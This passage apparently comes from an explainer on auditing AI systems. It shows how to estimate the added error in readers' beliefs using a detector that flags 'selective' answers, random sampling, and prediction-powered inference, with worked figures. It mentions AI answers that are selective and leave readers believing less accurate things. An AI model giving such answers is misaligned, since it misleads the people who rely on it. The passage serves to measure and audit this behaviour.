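More than half of the flagged answers are fine, so developers shouldn't treat a flag as proof. But human tests of flagged answers would find selective ones more than three times as often as tests of randomly chosen answers. Researchers also need to test a random sample of the unflagged answers, to find out what the detector misses. They can then weight the two averages by the size of each group:

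0.25 × (−3.3) + 0.75 × (−19.2) ≈ −15.2

This matches the true average apart from rounding. If they tested only the flagged answers, they would conclude that the system hardly helps its readers.

Predictions of belief change can be combined with human results in a similar way, through a method called prediction-powered inference. Researchers have a model predict the added error of every answer, test a random sample on people, and use the sample to correct the predictions:

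estimate = average prediction for all answers + average of (human result − prediction) in the sample

Suppose the model's predictions average −10 across all 1,000 answers. In the sample tested on people, the predictions average −9 but the human results average −14, so the correction is −5 and the estimate for all the answers is −15. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that this adjustment is designed not to add bias even if the predictions are poor. When researchers also tune how much weight the predictions get, the estimate should be at least as precise as one from the human results alone.

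How much human testing this saves depends on how closely the predictions correlate with measured added error. With 100 human-tested questions, the margin of error around a system's average was about 3 points. Adding predictions for a very large number of other questions would reduce it only to about 2.7 points if the correlation were 0.46, but to about 1.6 points if it were 0.85. Without predictions, reaching 1.6 points would take about 360 human-tested questions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) includes one application in which AI predictions added little to what researchers already knew from measuring the outcome beforehand.

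*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers split a budget between collecting human data and generating predictions. Auditors would need to repeat the human tests whenever the AI system or the screening model changes, because a correction based on one system's answers may be wrong for another's.
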